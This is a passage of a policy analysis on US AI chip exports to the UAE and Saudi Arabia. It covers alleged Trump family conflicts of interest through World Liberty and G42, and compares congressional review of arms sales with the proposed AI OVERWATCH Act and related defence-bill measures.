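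| 13–15 May 2025 | BIS drops enforcement of the chip caps, and Trump unveils the Abu Dhabi campus | Government announcements |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commerce Department authorises chips for G42 | Government announcement |
| 31 January 2026 | The Wall Street Journal reveals the 49 percent stake | Newspaper report |
| 10 July 2026 | G42 no longer needs licences for AI chips | BIS rule |

Aryam initially paid half of the $500 million. About $187 million went to Trump family entities, one of them 70 percent owned by the president, and $31 million went to entities linked to Witkoff, according to a letter from House Oversight Democrats (2026) that draws on press reports. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its top lawyer took two of the five seats on World Liberty's board, alongside Eric Trump and Witkoff's son Zach. World Liberty reportedly had no product on the market when the deal was signed,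 which makes the price harder to explain as an ordinary investment.

MGX spent the $2 billion on a share of Binance, so the money itself did not go to the Trumps. The family gained because MGX paid in USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar. For each token, World Liberty holds a dollar's worth of safe assets and keeps the interest until the owner cashes the token in. Binance still held more than $2 billion of USD1 in July 2025. At a 4 percent return, the assets behind those tokens would earn $80 million a year, of which about $30 million would go to the Trump family, according to a Bloomberg estimate that the Senate Democrats cite.

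The president's financial disclosure for 2025 shows more than $1.4 billion in income from cryptocurrency, nearly $800 million of it from World Liberty, according to *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals* (Henderson, 2026). His financial interest in the company is well documented, but the claim that the Emirati money influenced his decisions about chips remains an inference.

Democrats base that inference mainly on timing and secrecy. The Senate report lists ten decisions since January 2025 that benefited the UAE, including the Cerebras clearance, an arms sale and the pardon of Binance's founder. According to The Jerusalem Post, Kamlager-Dove said of the July 2026 rule that "it smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". For a year, Congress and the public debated the chip sales without knowing that G42's chairman was the president's business partner. If the stake had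 been public in May 2025, legislators from both parties who were asking for guardrails would have had a much stronger reason to insist on them.

Other facts fit the theory less well. Dropping the chip caps helped dozens of countries and pleased American chipmakers. The Commerce Department held back G42's chips for six months after the campus announcement, then gave G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain identical approvals. The White House was also openly seeking Emirati investment in the United States, which could explain much of its generosity. The July 2026 rule, which only the UAE got, is harder to explain, although the country's part in the war with Iran is one possible reason.

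Everyone accused of wrongdoing who has commented rejects the charge:

- The White House denies any conflict of interest, and so does World Liberty (IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026)).
- Trump said in November 2026 that he knew little about the company and could not tell his sons to stop running it (IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Defends Sons' Crypto Business* (2026)).
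- World Liberty says Trump had no part in the Aryam deal and no longer has a role in the company. Its spokesperson added that nobody there "works for the U.S. Government".
- Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said that MGX chose to pay in USD1 and that Binance gave the currency no special treatment (FintecDaily's *Circle 股东、孙宇晨先后起诉，特朗普家族加密生意 WLFI 争议不断* (2026)).

The UAE's ambassador presents the easier access as something his country earned. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (2026), he credited decades of cooperation across six American presidencies and the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, which Biden granted before any of these transactions.

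If World Liberty is right that Trump stayed out of the negotiations, that would weaken a bribery case. It matters less for a conflict of interest, which exists when an official stands to gain from a decision, whether or not the gain persuaded him.

### What ethics law can do

The main federal conflict-of-interest law makes it a crime for officials to take part in matters that affect their own finances, but it does not apply to the president. He must disclose his holdings, but he does not have to sell them or leave a decision to somebody else. The law applies to advisers such as Witkoff and David Sacks, though the White House can grant them waivers.

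The Constitution's Foreign Emoluments Clause does give Congress a role by barring federal officeholders from accepting payments from a "King, Prince, or foreign State" without its consent. House Oversight Democrats' *Professionalized Corruption* (2026) argues that cryptocurrency has made the clause easier to evade. In Trump's first term, foreign governments could rent only so many of his hotel rooms, but they can buy an almost unlimited number of digital tokens, and there is little public information about who is buying.

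A shareholder in Circle, a company whose stablecoin competes with USD1, tested the clause on 22 October 2026 by suing Trump, World Liberty and Witkoff in federal court in Washington. He wants the court to declare the profits unconstitutional, recover the money and make Trump disclose any other foreign payments in cryptocurrency. Circle says it did not approve the lawsuit. The court has not ruled.

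The case could depend on whose money it was. The complaint describes MGX as a creation of the UAE government, which makes its payment easier to attribute to a foreign state. Aryam may have been Tahnoon's private investment, although he is a senior official and a member of a ruling family. Timing also matters because Trump was not yet president when the first $250 million was due, though the plaintiff says millions more from the sale reached him after he took office. The defendants could also argue that a payment for shares at a fair price is not an emolument.

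Congress cannot easily enforce the clause. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that individual members of Congress could not sue Trump over foreign payments to his businesses. Either chamber can investigate, and Congress can vote to refuse consent to the payments, but neither step would force him to return the money.

### Requests for an investigation

In September 2025, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Elise Slotkin asked the State Department's inspector general to examine what Witkoff and Sacks had done to promote the chip sales. They said neither man had disclosed his financial ties to Tahnoon. Witkoff's connection was World Liberty. Sacks's was older and less direct. The New York Times had reported that Abu Dhabi's wealth fund was an early investor in Craft Ventures, which he helped start in 2017.

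The inspector general's reply of 12 December acknowledged the request but did not commit the office to an investigation, and it appeared to be a standard response, according to Middle East Eye's *State Department watchdog asked to investigate senior Trump officials*. The office would have struggled to examine Sacks's part anyway, because he worked for the White House, which has no inspector general.

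On 11 February 2026, fifteen House Democrats asked the Commerce Department's acting inspector general, Duane Townsend, to establish whether the White House or the Commerce Department had made the decision, whether any agency had objected, and whether the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had shared the applications with State, Defense and Energy in time. Townsend was well placed to find out because BIS keeps the licence files. The legislators overstated their case when they wrote that Trump had approved 500,000 chips in May 2025, since that was only a preliminary plan.

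Townsend has not announced an investigation. The same month, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the federal prosecutor in Delaware about the matter, because one of the Aryam companies is registered there (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

Legislators could question the State Department's Helberg in person on 24 February, when he was the only witness before the House Foreign Affairs Committee, according to Legis1's *State Department's Helberg Pitches "Pax Silica" to House Foreign Affairs Panel*. Pax Silica is the department's programme for securing supplies of AI technology with allied countries. The day before the hearing, G42 had announced an "Assurance Compute Framework" as part of the programme, meant to show that American chips abroad stay under proper control. Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's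 'model' work*, reported that Helberg called the announcement significant and described it as a pilot.

When Democrats asked Helberg about the 49 percent stake, he answered that the UAE was an "incredibly important partner" and investor, according to a news report republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. His answer supports the partnership but does not address whether the stake affected the chip decisions. Separately, the Senate Banking Democrats object to the G42 framework because a company that wants to buy more chips is helping to write the standards for buyers. But industry often drafts technical standards, and G42 knows its own data centres better than officials do. The objection would be much weaker if an independent body checked the results and published them.

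Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove has said she will open an investigation as a subcommittee chair once Democrats hold the House majority (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, *Kamlager-Dove Pursues Investigation into Corrupt Trump, UAE AI Chip Deal*, 2026). From January 2027, House committees could subpoena World Liberty's records and the contracts that Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle have signed with G42. G42 is largely out of reach while it remains an Emirati company, but Congress will be able to subpoena it if it becomes an American one to keep its chips.

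## Should Congress be able to block a chip export as it can an arms sale?

Congress gets advance notice of large arms sales and can vote to block them, but no such vote has ever stopped a sale, because the president can veto the resolution. Legislators have proposed a similar review for AI chips in the AI OVERWATCH Act. The bills as introduced would apply this review to exports to China and other adversaries, not to licences for Saudi Arabia or the UAE. They would also remove the licence requirement for many American-run data centres in the Gulf. A version of the act is in the annual defence bill, whose negotiated text is dated 8 December 2026. As of 9 December, neither chamber had held its final vote on the bill.

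### How Congress reviews an arms sale

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 requires the executive branch to notify Congress before the US government sells major weapons abroad or licenses a company to do so. For a buyer such as the UAE, the traditional notification thresholds are $14 million for major defence equipment and $50 million for other military goods and services, and Congress has 30 calendar days after notification to object. For NATO members, Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, the thresholds are $25 million and $100 million, and the review lasts 15 days. In April 2025 Trump told officials to ask Congress to raise the thresholds.

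A legislator who objects introduces a joint resolution of disapproval. If the Senate Foreign Relations Committee doesn't act on the resolution within ten days, any senator can ask the full chamber to take it up. Debate time is limited, which prevents a filibuster. The House has no equivalent way to force the resolution out of committee, so its majority can ignore one it dislikes.

Most of the bargaining over an arms sale happens before the formal notice to Congress. The State Department first shows the proposed sale to the chairs and ranking members of the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Foreign Relations committees. By custom, it waits until all four have cleared the sale, so any one of them can delay it for months by asking questions or demanding changes. The law doesn't require this wait, and in February 2025 the Trump administration formally notified Congress of arms sales to Israel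 that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs, had not cleared.

The president can also skip the 30-day wait by certifying that an emergency requires the sale in the interest of national security.

### Why a block has to survive a veto

Congress originally had a stronger power to block arms sales. Under the 1976 act, the two chambers could stop a sale by passing a concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto. They came close in 1981, when Ronald Reagan wanted to sell radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia. The House voted against the sale, but the Senate allowed it by 52 votes to 48, a result that three senators could have reversed by switching sides.

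The Supreme Court removed that power in a case about deportation. Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. Immigration officials let him remain, but the House used a clause in immigration law to overrule them. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the court held that the House could not do this. It reasoned that a vote that changes someone's legal rights is legislation, so it must pass both chambers and go to the president for signature or veto.

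The ruling undermined similar clauses across federal law, and in 1986 Congress rewrote the Arms Export Control Act to require a joint resolution to block a sale. A president who wants the sale will veto the resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, so he needs only 34 of 100 senators on his side. The same would be true of a resolution to block a chip licence. Congress could not constitutionally give itself, or one of its committees, the power to cancel licences without giving the president a chance to veto the cancellation.

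Congress can influence a sale without winning the final vote. In 1986 both chambers passed a resolution against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. Reagan vetoed it but dropped the package's shoulder-fired Stinger missiles, which legislators feared might reach terrorists. The Senate then fell one vote short of overriding the veto, 66 to 34.

### The 2019 sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE

The fullest modern test of congressional review of arms sales involved Saudi Arabia and the UAE, both of which now want AI chips. In June 2018 Robert Menendez, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, refused to clear precision-guided bombs for the two countries because their air campaign in Yemen was killing civilians. The administration respected his hold for almost a year.

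On 24 May 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared an emergency over threats from Iran. He used it to push through 22 arms transfers to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Jordan, worth about $8.1 billion, without the normal review. The Senate passed resolutions against all 22 in June, with a few Republicans joining the Democrats. The House passed three of the resolutions in July, and Trump vetoed them on 24 July.

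Five days later, the Senate failed to override him. The vote on the first resolution was 45 to 40, and an override needed 57 votes, two-thirds of those voting. The sales went ahead. In 2020 the State Department's inspector general found that the department had followed the law in certifying the emergency but had not fully assessed the risk that the bombs would kill civilians.

The informal hold delayed the bombs for longer than the formal review period could have. The emergency clause let the administration bypass both once it was willing to accept the political damage. Senators from the president's own party publicly voted against him, but the votes did not stop the sale.

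Later attempts involving the UAE did not get as far as a veto. In December 2020 the Senate narrowly rejected resolutions against a $23 billion sale of F-35 fighters, drones and munitions. The fighter sale stalled anyway, partly because the Biden administration wanted assurances about Huawei equipment in Emirati networks. In June 2025 the Senate voted down an attempt by Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, to block sales of military equipment to the UAE and Qatar. Murphy objected to both governments' dealings with President Trump, including MGX's use of his family's digital currency.

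### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would do

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced H.R. 6875, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), on 18 December 2025, soon after Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to China. His six original co-sponsors were also Republicans. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) and apply to six countries: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro.

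It covers more chips than BIS's upper class of advanced computing items. It would include any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and weaker chips with a high enough performance density or very fast connections to memory or to other chips. The connection speed test is useful because a chip with modest processing power can still run large AI models well if it can move data quickly.

BIS would need to require a licence for each export to a company that is located in one of the six countries, or has its headquarters or ultimate parent there. It could not avoid the review by issuing a general licence. At least 30 days before approving an application, it would have to send House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking:

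- the number and type of chips, the end user and all the licence conditions
- a certification that enforceable safeguards will keep the buyer from helping an adversary's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber operations
- a certification that American customers will still be able to get all the chips they want
- a certification that the sale will not erode the US lead over the buyer's country in total computing power
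- the analysis behind each certification, and any dissenting assessment by the Director of National Intelligence.

The certifications might restrict sales more than the vote would. If Nvidia cannot meet all US demand, BIS could not honestly certify that a large sale to China would leave American buyers unaffected. Officials would then have to refuse the licence or sign a certification that the committees could check against the analysis.

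If Congress enacted a joint resolution within the 30 days, BIS could not issue the licence. The House bill copies this procedure from the one for arms sales, including the protection against a Senate filibuster. But the bill sets no minimum value, so even an order for a single server would go to Congress. It also has no emergency waiver.

The bill would cancel existing licences for the six countries and ban new ones until 14 days after the administration gave Congress a strategy on adversaries' access to chips. It sets no deadline for the strategy, so an administration could write it quickly to resume sales or leave the ban in place indefinitely.

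The Senate bill, S. 4456, is stricter about the most powerful chips but gives Congress less say over the rest. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced this version of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 30 April with two other Republicans and three Democrats, including Elizabeth Warren. It would bar BIS from licensing a class of "restricted" chips for export to adversaries. The class includes any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 21,000, about half that of a GB300, and many less powerful ones that reach the market after 1 January 2026. The ban would have no end date, but BIS could change the thresholds two years after submitting the strategy if a majority of the Operating Committee agreed.

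For chips below that level, such as the H200, the Senate bill keeps the 30-day notice and adds a certification that the sale will not harm national security, but it leaves out the disapproval resolution. Congress would learn of a licence in advance but could block it only by passing ordinary legislation, which a Senate minority could filibuster.

Mast tried to combine the two in June. His amendment to the House defence bill used most of the Senate wording and restored the joint resolution, but without the fast procedures. Blocking an export would have been nearly impossible without them, because Congress seldom passes a contested law through the normal process in 30 days. The only licensing information a resolution could include was the buyer and the number and type of chips. Congress could therefore have voted in public without revealing prices or security conditions, which ECRA normally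 keeps confidential.

### The defence bill

The annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), sets policy for the armed forces, and legislators often attach other measures to it because it almost always passes. The fiscal 2027 bill began as H.R. 8800 in the House and S. 4784 in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Banks got his bill into the Senate version in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026).

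Democrats then opposed the defence bill to protest against the war with Iran, a reason unrelated to chips. They blocked the Senate version in mid-July, and the House passed its own on 22 July by only 216 votes to 212, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026).

The chip measures had wider support. Leaders of both chambers agreed to include them, and on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed, shortly before opening a televised hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), followed on 8 December. The House Rules Committee was due to consider it the next day, before final votes in both chambers, according to the South China Morning Post report cited in Techkoll's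 *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

The package contains three export control measures. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (Business Times, 2026) reports that the package's version of the OVERWATCH Act aims to block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would also get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which is based on Bloomberg's reporting. The measure also includes language, backed by the Pennsylvania Republican Dave McCormick, on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres.

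| | House bill, December 2025 | Senate bill, April 2026 | Mast's amendment, June 2026 | Defence bill, December 2026, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destinations | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Venezuela under Maduro | The first five, plus other embargoed countries the State Department designates | Same as the Senate bill | China and other countries of concern |
| Notice to Congress | 30 days | 30 days, or 60 if BIS submits the licence in the summer | Same as the Senate bill | 30 days |
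| Way to block a licence | Joint resolution, with fast procedures | None | Joint resolution, without fast procedures | Congress can block within the 30 days |
| Strongest chips | No separate ban | Ban with no end date | Ban with no end date | Ban for at least 18 months |
| Exemption for trusted US companies | Yes | Yes, with customer checks | Yes, with customer checks | Not reported |

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require some way of following advanced AI chips after export, such as tracking their location or monitoring inventories, according to Faisal. Under a June version, an amendment by Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, the department would first consult State, Defense and Energy in assessing which methods can reliably verify a chip's location. The third measure, the Match Act, restricts sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, mainly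 those of the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. It gives the Dutch and Japanese governments 150 days to adopt matching controls.

The president's veto weakens Congress's review of individual sales, but it is much less of an obstacle to measures in the defence bill. Trump could veto a resolution against one licence with little political risk, but to stop these measures he would have to veto the whole bill. When he vetoed the annual defence bill in December 2020, over other provisions, both chambers overrode him within ten days, the only override of his first term.

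### What the bills would change in the Gulf

Congress would not review a licence to ship chips to G42 or Humain under any of the three versions set out in full above. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are not on the House bill's list of countries. The State Department could not add them under the Senate bill either, because that bill lets it designate only countries that were under a US arms embargo on 1 January 2026. Neither The Business Times nor Faisal reports that negotiators extended the review to friendly countries in the December text.

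The review would still affect the region in a few cases. If a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai wanted Nvidia chips, the licence would go to the committees, because the law treats a subsidiary according to its parent company's country. The remote access language could also affect Gulf data centres with Chinese customers. BIS already requires licences for large arrangements of this kind under its November rule, but it could withdraw that rule without asking Congress, which it could not do with a statute.

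Of the three measures, the Chip Security Act might matter most for G42. Warren, who supports all of them, said at the hearing with Huang that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", so that officials can tell which country it goes to. In July 2026, BIS stopped reviewing G42's orders before the chips leave, and a location check would give it some information afterwards. The check would detect a server that had moved from Abu Dhabi to China, but not a Chinese engineer using a server still in Abu Dhabi.

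The exemption in the bills would instead loosen export controls. BIS would designate certain American companies as "trusted United States persons". These companies could ship advanced chips to any non-adversary country without the licence now required on regional stability grounds, as long as they or their subsidiaries owned and controlled the chips in use. A trusted company would have to meet security standards, keep at least half of its total computing power in the United States and submit to annual audits or attestations. Owners based in countries of concern could hold no more than 10 percent of it. The Senate bill adds checks on customers.

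In Saudi Arabia, this exemption could remove the need for many licences. Suppose Microsoft became a trusted company and wanted to install 50,000 of its own GB300 chips in Riyadh. Today its supplier needs a licence, so State, Defense and Energy can review the plan and BIS can set conditions. Under the exemption, Microsoft could ship the chips once BIS had approved its general standards, and Congress would receive no notice. If Humain bought the same chips and rented them to Microsoft, the exemption would not apply, because Humain would own them.

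Ownership would also decide how the exemption applied to Stargate UAE. G42 is building the site, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. Chips owned by Oracle could qualify even in a building owned by G42, but chips owned by G42 could not, whoever operated them. MGX's stake in OpenAI would not disqualify OpenAI, because the ownership limit covers investors from adversary countries, not the Gulf.

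The exemption would make little immediate difference in the UAE, because BIS's July rule already lets eight American companies receive any number of chips there. The rule requires no audits and does not limit how much of their computing power the companies move abroad. The bills would still allow companies to use this easier route, so a company that wanted to build in both countries would have to meet the trusted-company standards only for Saudi Arabia.

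The exemption also has looser limits than the one in Biden's diffusion rule. That rule would have barred a trusted American cloud company from placing more than 7 percent of its AI computing capacity in a single country such as the UAE. The OVERWATCH bills limit only the total outside the United States, so a company could put nearly half its capacity in the Gulf.

Both bills tell BIS to consider offering a similar exemption to allies. The Senate bill defines allies by the country groups as they stood on 1 January 2026, six months before the UAE joined A:5, so G42 could not qualify as an allied company. The House bill does not define "allies", and BIS might read the word to include the UAE.

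### If the arms sale rules had applied to G42

Suppose the Arms Export Control Act's rules had covered AI chips when the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 GB300s for G42. Warren and Meeks put the combined value of the G42 and Humain approvals at about $1 billion, so G42's half would have been worth around $500 million, far above the thresholds. The UAE is not among the countries with a 15-day review. If the department had sent its formal notice on 19 November 2025, instead of announcing an approval, the timetable would have looked like this:

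| Date in 2025 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | 0 | Congress receives the notice, and a senator introduces a resolution |
| 29 November | 10 | Senators can try to force the resolution out of committee |
| 8 December | 19 | Both chambers have passed it and send it to the president |
| 19 December | 30 | The president vetoes it on the last day he can, and the review period ends |
| 20 December | 31 | BIS can issue the licence |

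The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a resolution. Even if both chambers passed one in under three weeks, with Thanksgiving in between, he could use up the rest of the period by waiting to sign or veto it. Congress could still vote to override a veto after that, since it can stop a sale by law until delivery, but it would need the same two-thirds majority.

If every member voted, an override would take 67 senators and about 290 representatives. Republicans held 53 Senate seats at the time, so even with all 47 members of the Democratic caucus in favor, an override would have needed 20 Republican senators, along with more than 70 House Republicans. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, had asked for guardrails on the Gulf deals, but that is a much smaller step than voting to override a Republican president. The Democratic majorities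 that take office in January 2027 will also need Republican votes for an override.

The formal 30-day wait would probably not have delayed G42's chips. Emirati officials did not report a first delivery until May 2026, about five months after the wait would have ended. Humain would have had less time between the end of its review, on 19 December, and its first delivery, because it had chips by 29 December. For an ordinary application, the wait would add 30 days to the 39 that an uncontested licence can take, for a total of 69.

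The informal stage would have mattered more. If Commerce had followed the State Department's custom, it would have shown its plan to Meeks and Warren before sending the notice. They could have asked how G42 must check its customers and whether inspectors could enter its data centres, and refused to clear the chips until they got answers. Commerce left these facts out of its November statement. It could still have ignored Meeks and Warren and sent the notice.

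None of this would have applied to G42's new orders after BIS put the company on its list of approved recipients in July 2026, because there was no longer a licence to notify Congress about. A review of Gulf exports would therefore have to cover general rules as well as licences. For exports to adversaries, the OVERWATCH bills address this problem by forbidding general licences. Congress can already try to overturn a general rule under the Congressional Review Act, but the president can veto that resolution too.

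### The case for a power to block

Supporters' first argument is consistency. FDD Action (2026), which lobbies for stronger controls, pointed out that Congress has reviewed arms sales since 1976 and argued that it should treat advanced chips the same way. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025), Mast justified the comparison by saying that technologies that shift military power require congressional oversight. The sponsors apply this reasoning only to adversaries, but it could extend to other countries. A $14 million missile sale to the UAE goes to Congress, while BIS could approve hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips for G42 without notifying Congress.

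The comparison with arms sales is imperfect because most AI chips in Abu Dhabi will do commercial work, while a missile is only a weapon. Congress put weapons and dual-use goods under separate laws partly for that reason. But BIS controls these chips because they could strengthen a country's military. If that risk is serious enough for four departments to review, it is hard to argue that it is too minor to report to Congress.

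Requiring notice to Congress would also make officials explain their decisions. Before the chips left, BIS would have to identify the buyer, set out the conditions and certify that those conditions work. If the safeguards later failed, the committees could question officials about the signed certification. In November 2025 the Commerce Department reversed its reported refusal to let G42 own chips and gave no reason. It could still have reversed the refusal under a review, but Meeks and Warren would have had the details before the decision was final.

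The prospect of a fight in Congress can also change what officials do. Reagan dropped the Stingers although Congress never overrode his veto, and Menendez's hold kept the bombs from the Gulf for almost a year. An administration that had to defend G42's terms to four legislators might have insisted on stronger terms from the start. It might also have told Sheikh Tahnoon that it could not get the deal through Congress without outside audits. Reagan's case is the better evidence, because an administration can end a hold by declaring an emergency, as happened in 2019.

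### The case against it

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, attacked the OVERWATCH Act as a threat to the president's authority. In January 2026 he endorsed a social media post that called it the work of "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff. That description was wrong, since Mast and his co-sponsors were all Republicans, including the chairmen of the House Intelligence and China committees. On 21 January, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2.

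The argument for leaving these decisions to the president has merit, because a president who negotiates with a foreign government needs to be able to keep his promises. The UAE agreed to invest in America and distance itself from Huawei in return for access to chips. If legislators could reopen the deal each time G42 placed an order, foreign governments would have less reason to rely on American promises, and the next one might offer less in return. But the president controls these exports only because Congress delegated that power to him, and the executive branch itself left the promise of chips to the UAE unsettled for six months.

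Nvidia's public position has changed. In 2025 it fought the Gain AI Act, a bill that would have made chipmakers offer scarce chips to American customers before selling them to China and other embargoed countries. In September it argued that the bill addressed a shortage that did not exist and would restrict competition worldwide. In early December, Huang called the bill even more harmful to the United States than Biden's diffusion rule. With White House support, Nvidia got the measure removed from that year's defence bill. Later that month, Mast introduced the OVERWATCH Act, which included a certification on American supply that served a similar purpose.

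By the hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang was in a weaker position. He acknowledged smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose his bill, then asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang replied that he did not recall the comment, according to Faisal. Three days before the hearing, Nvidia had announced that certain cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its tracking software, which can support US government audits. Nvidia had less to lose by then because it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China and was telling investors to expect no revenue from there.

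Nvidia's older argument about lost markets applies more strongly to the Gulf than to China. Washington wants G42 and Humain to keep buying American chips, whereas it would deliberately cut Chinese buyers off from the best ones. The sponsors say their bill recognises the difference. Mast promised it would speed up exports to allies, and Moolenaar said Americans wanted their AI to boost growth for friends and partners while keeping it from China's military. But their exemption helps American companies in the Gulf and does little for Gulf companies that want to own chips.

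The practical objection is that congressional review could delay exports. A 30-day review would be short compared with the time Gulf buyers have already waited, and they could plan around it. But an informal hold has no end date, and chips lose value as newer ones reach the market. The hold also gives legislators their bargaining power, so Congress could not easily keep that power without the delay. It could require the committees' leaders to lift a hold after a fixed time, but the administration would then have less reason to meet their demands.

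Legislators might also use a hold for purposes that have nothing to do with chips. The UAE denies accusations that it has armed one side in Sudan's civil war. A senator could delay G42's servers to change Emirati policy in Sudan, as Menendez delayed bombs over Yemen. The connection would usually be looser with chips than it was with the bombs, which the buyers were using in the war. Executive officials have done much the same, though, as when Howard Lutnick held back licences to obtain investment plans.

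The United States can lose arms buyers to other suppliers. The UAE ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France in December 2021 and suspended talks on the F-35 later that month. Congress had declined to block the F-35 sale a year earlier, so the UAE was probably discouraged less by congressional review than by American conditions on its use of the aircraft and its ties to Huawei. G42 had fewer alternatives in 2025, when Huawei could offer the UAE only a few thousand of its older chips. Holding up sales of Nvidia's best chips would become riskier for Washington if Chinese suppliers could fill a large order.

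## What other ways are there to share the decision?

Congress could take a larger part in chip export decisions without voting on whether to block each export. It could require confidential notice of large licences, public reports, a waiting period before a country's status improves, written opinions from other departments, or security criteria fixed by law. It could also go further than a veto and forbid any sale it has not approved. The United States has already tried several of these measures for weapons, firearms and supercomputers. Each would have covered some of the Gulf decisions and missed others. With notice of large licences, for example, legislators would have learned about G42's 35,000 chips but not about the rule that later ended G42's need for licences.

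### Confidential notice of large licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already notifies Congress before it licenses some exports. Its *Prior notifications to Congress*, a section of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), requires this when a contract includes at least $14 million of major military equipment that Commerce controls. The threshold is $25 million for countries in group A:5, so the UAE's move into that group in July 2026 also raised the value of equipment that BIS can license without telling Congress.

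The section does not cover AI chips, but BIS or Congress could extend it to them. Elizabeth Warren and Gregory Meeks estimated the value of the G42 and Humain approvals at $1 billion, which implies about $14,000 per GB300. At that price, a $14 million threshold would apply to orders of about 1,000 chips or more. Exporters of military equipment must also supply the signed contract, which for chips would show the quantity and price.

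Most of the benefit would come from private discussion before the formal notice, as it does with arms sales. In *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, Khawam (2026), a former State Department lawyer, puts that stage at 20 to 40 days and notes that committee staff get classified briefings and that officials can quietly change or drop a sale. That discretion would be useful in the Gulf, where a public refusal of G42 would embarrass the UAE's national security adviser, who chairs the company.

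The same secrecy keeps the public from learning what legislators found or whether they acted on it. The arrangement also depends on the administration's willingness to listen. Khawam writes, "Legislation can create oversight mechanisms, but it cannot compel good faith," and thinks that writing informal holds into law would probably be counterproductive because they work only while both branches want them to.

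A duty to notify, unlike a hold, is easy to write into law, and leaving it to BIS is risky because BIS can remove a requirement it created. In 2022 BIS created a similar notice for certain firearms, modelled on the one for military equipment (Federal Register, 2022). It removed that notice in September 2025 as part of the rollback described in *BIS Rescinds Biden-Era Firearms Export Rule* (2025), and the section is now blank, according to Counsel Stack's *Special Reporting and Notification*.

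### Public reports of totals and conditions

A public report would inform people who do not receive confidential notice, and it would not delay any shipment. BIS could publish the number of chips each country receives and the standard security conditions, while withholding prices and details of each site's defences.

Mohammed Soliman, the Gulf specialist who urged Commerce to publish its conditions for G42 and Humain, also wants them to serve as a "plug-and-play" framework that other countries in the Gulf, East Africa and South Asia could adopt. His proposal gives Congress no new role, but it would help legislators check officials' decisions by comparing each approval with a published standard.

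Congress could also extend its 2025 reporting law to all AI chip exports. The law now covers only blacklisted companies in embargoed countries, so this change would include exports to the Gulf. Most of the details would stay confidential unless Congress also changed the confidentiality rule.

Companies also worry about reporting. Mondaq's *New Legislation Expected to Increase Congressional Oversight of US Export Controls* advises them to consider publicity and government inquiries when deciding whether to seek a licence. If a company drops a sale because it could not defend the deal in public, the law has arguably served its purpose. But publicity could also discourage sound sales to politically unpopular buyers.

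A larger weakness is that a report comes after BIS has approved the chips. Licence totals would also omit G42 from July 2026 onward. To fill that gap, BIS would have to require companies on its list of approved UAE recipients to report the chips they receive.

### A wait before a country's status improves

In November 1997 Congress passed a law on exports of high-performance computers, the supercomputers of the time, to a list of countries that included China, Russia, India, Israel and Pakistan. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, the president could add a country to the list at once, but could remove one only 120 days after sending four congressional committees a report justifying the change. The law therefore slowed the president down only when he wanted to loosen controls.

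When BIS moved Lithuania to the most favourable tier in 2001, the change could not take effect until 120 days after Congress received the report, according to the rule as republished by vLex.

The UAE's upgrade took effect on 10 July 2026 without such a wait. If the 1997 wait had applied and Congress had received a report that day, the upgrade would have started on 7 November, just after the midterm elections. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler's testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee would have fallen on the fourth day of the wait, and the Democrats' August letters would have arrived while BIS could still change the terms.

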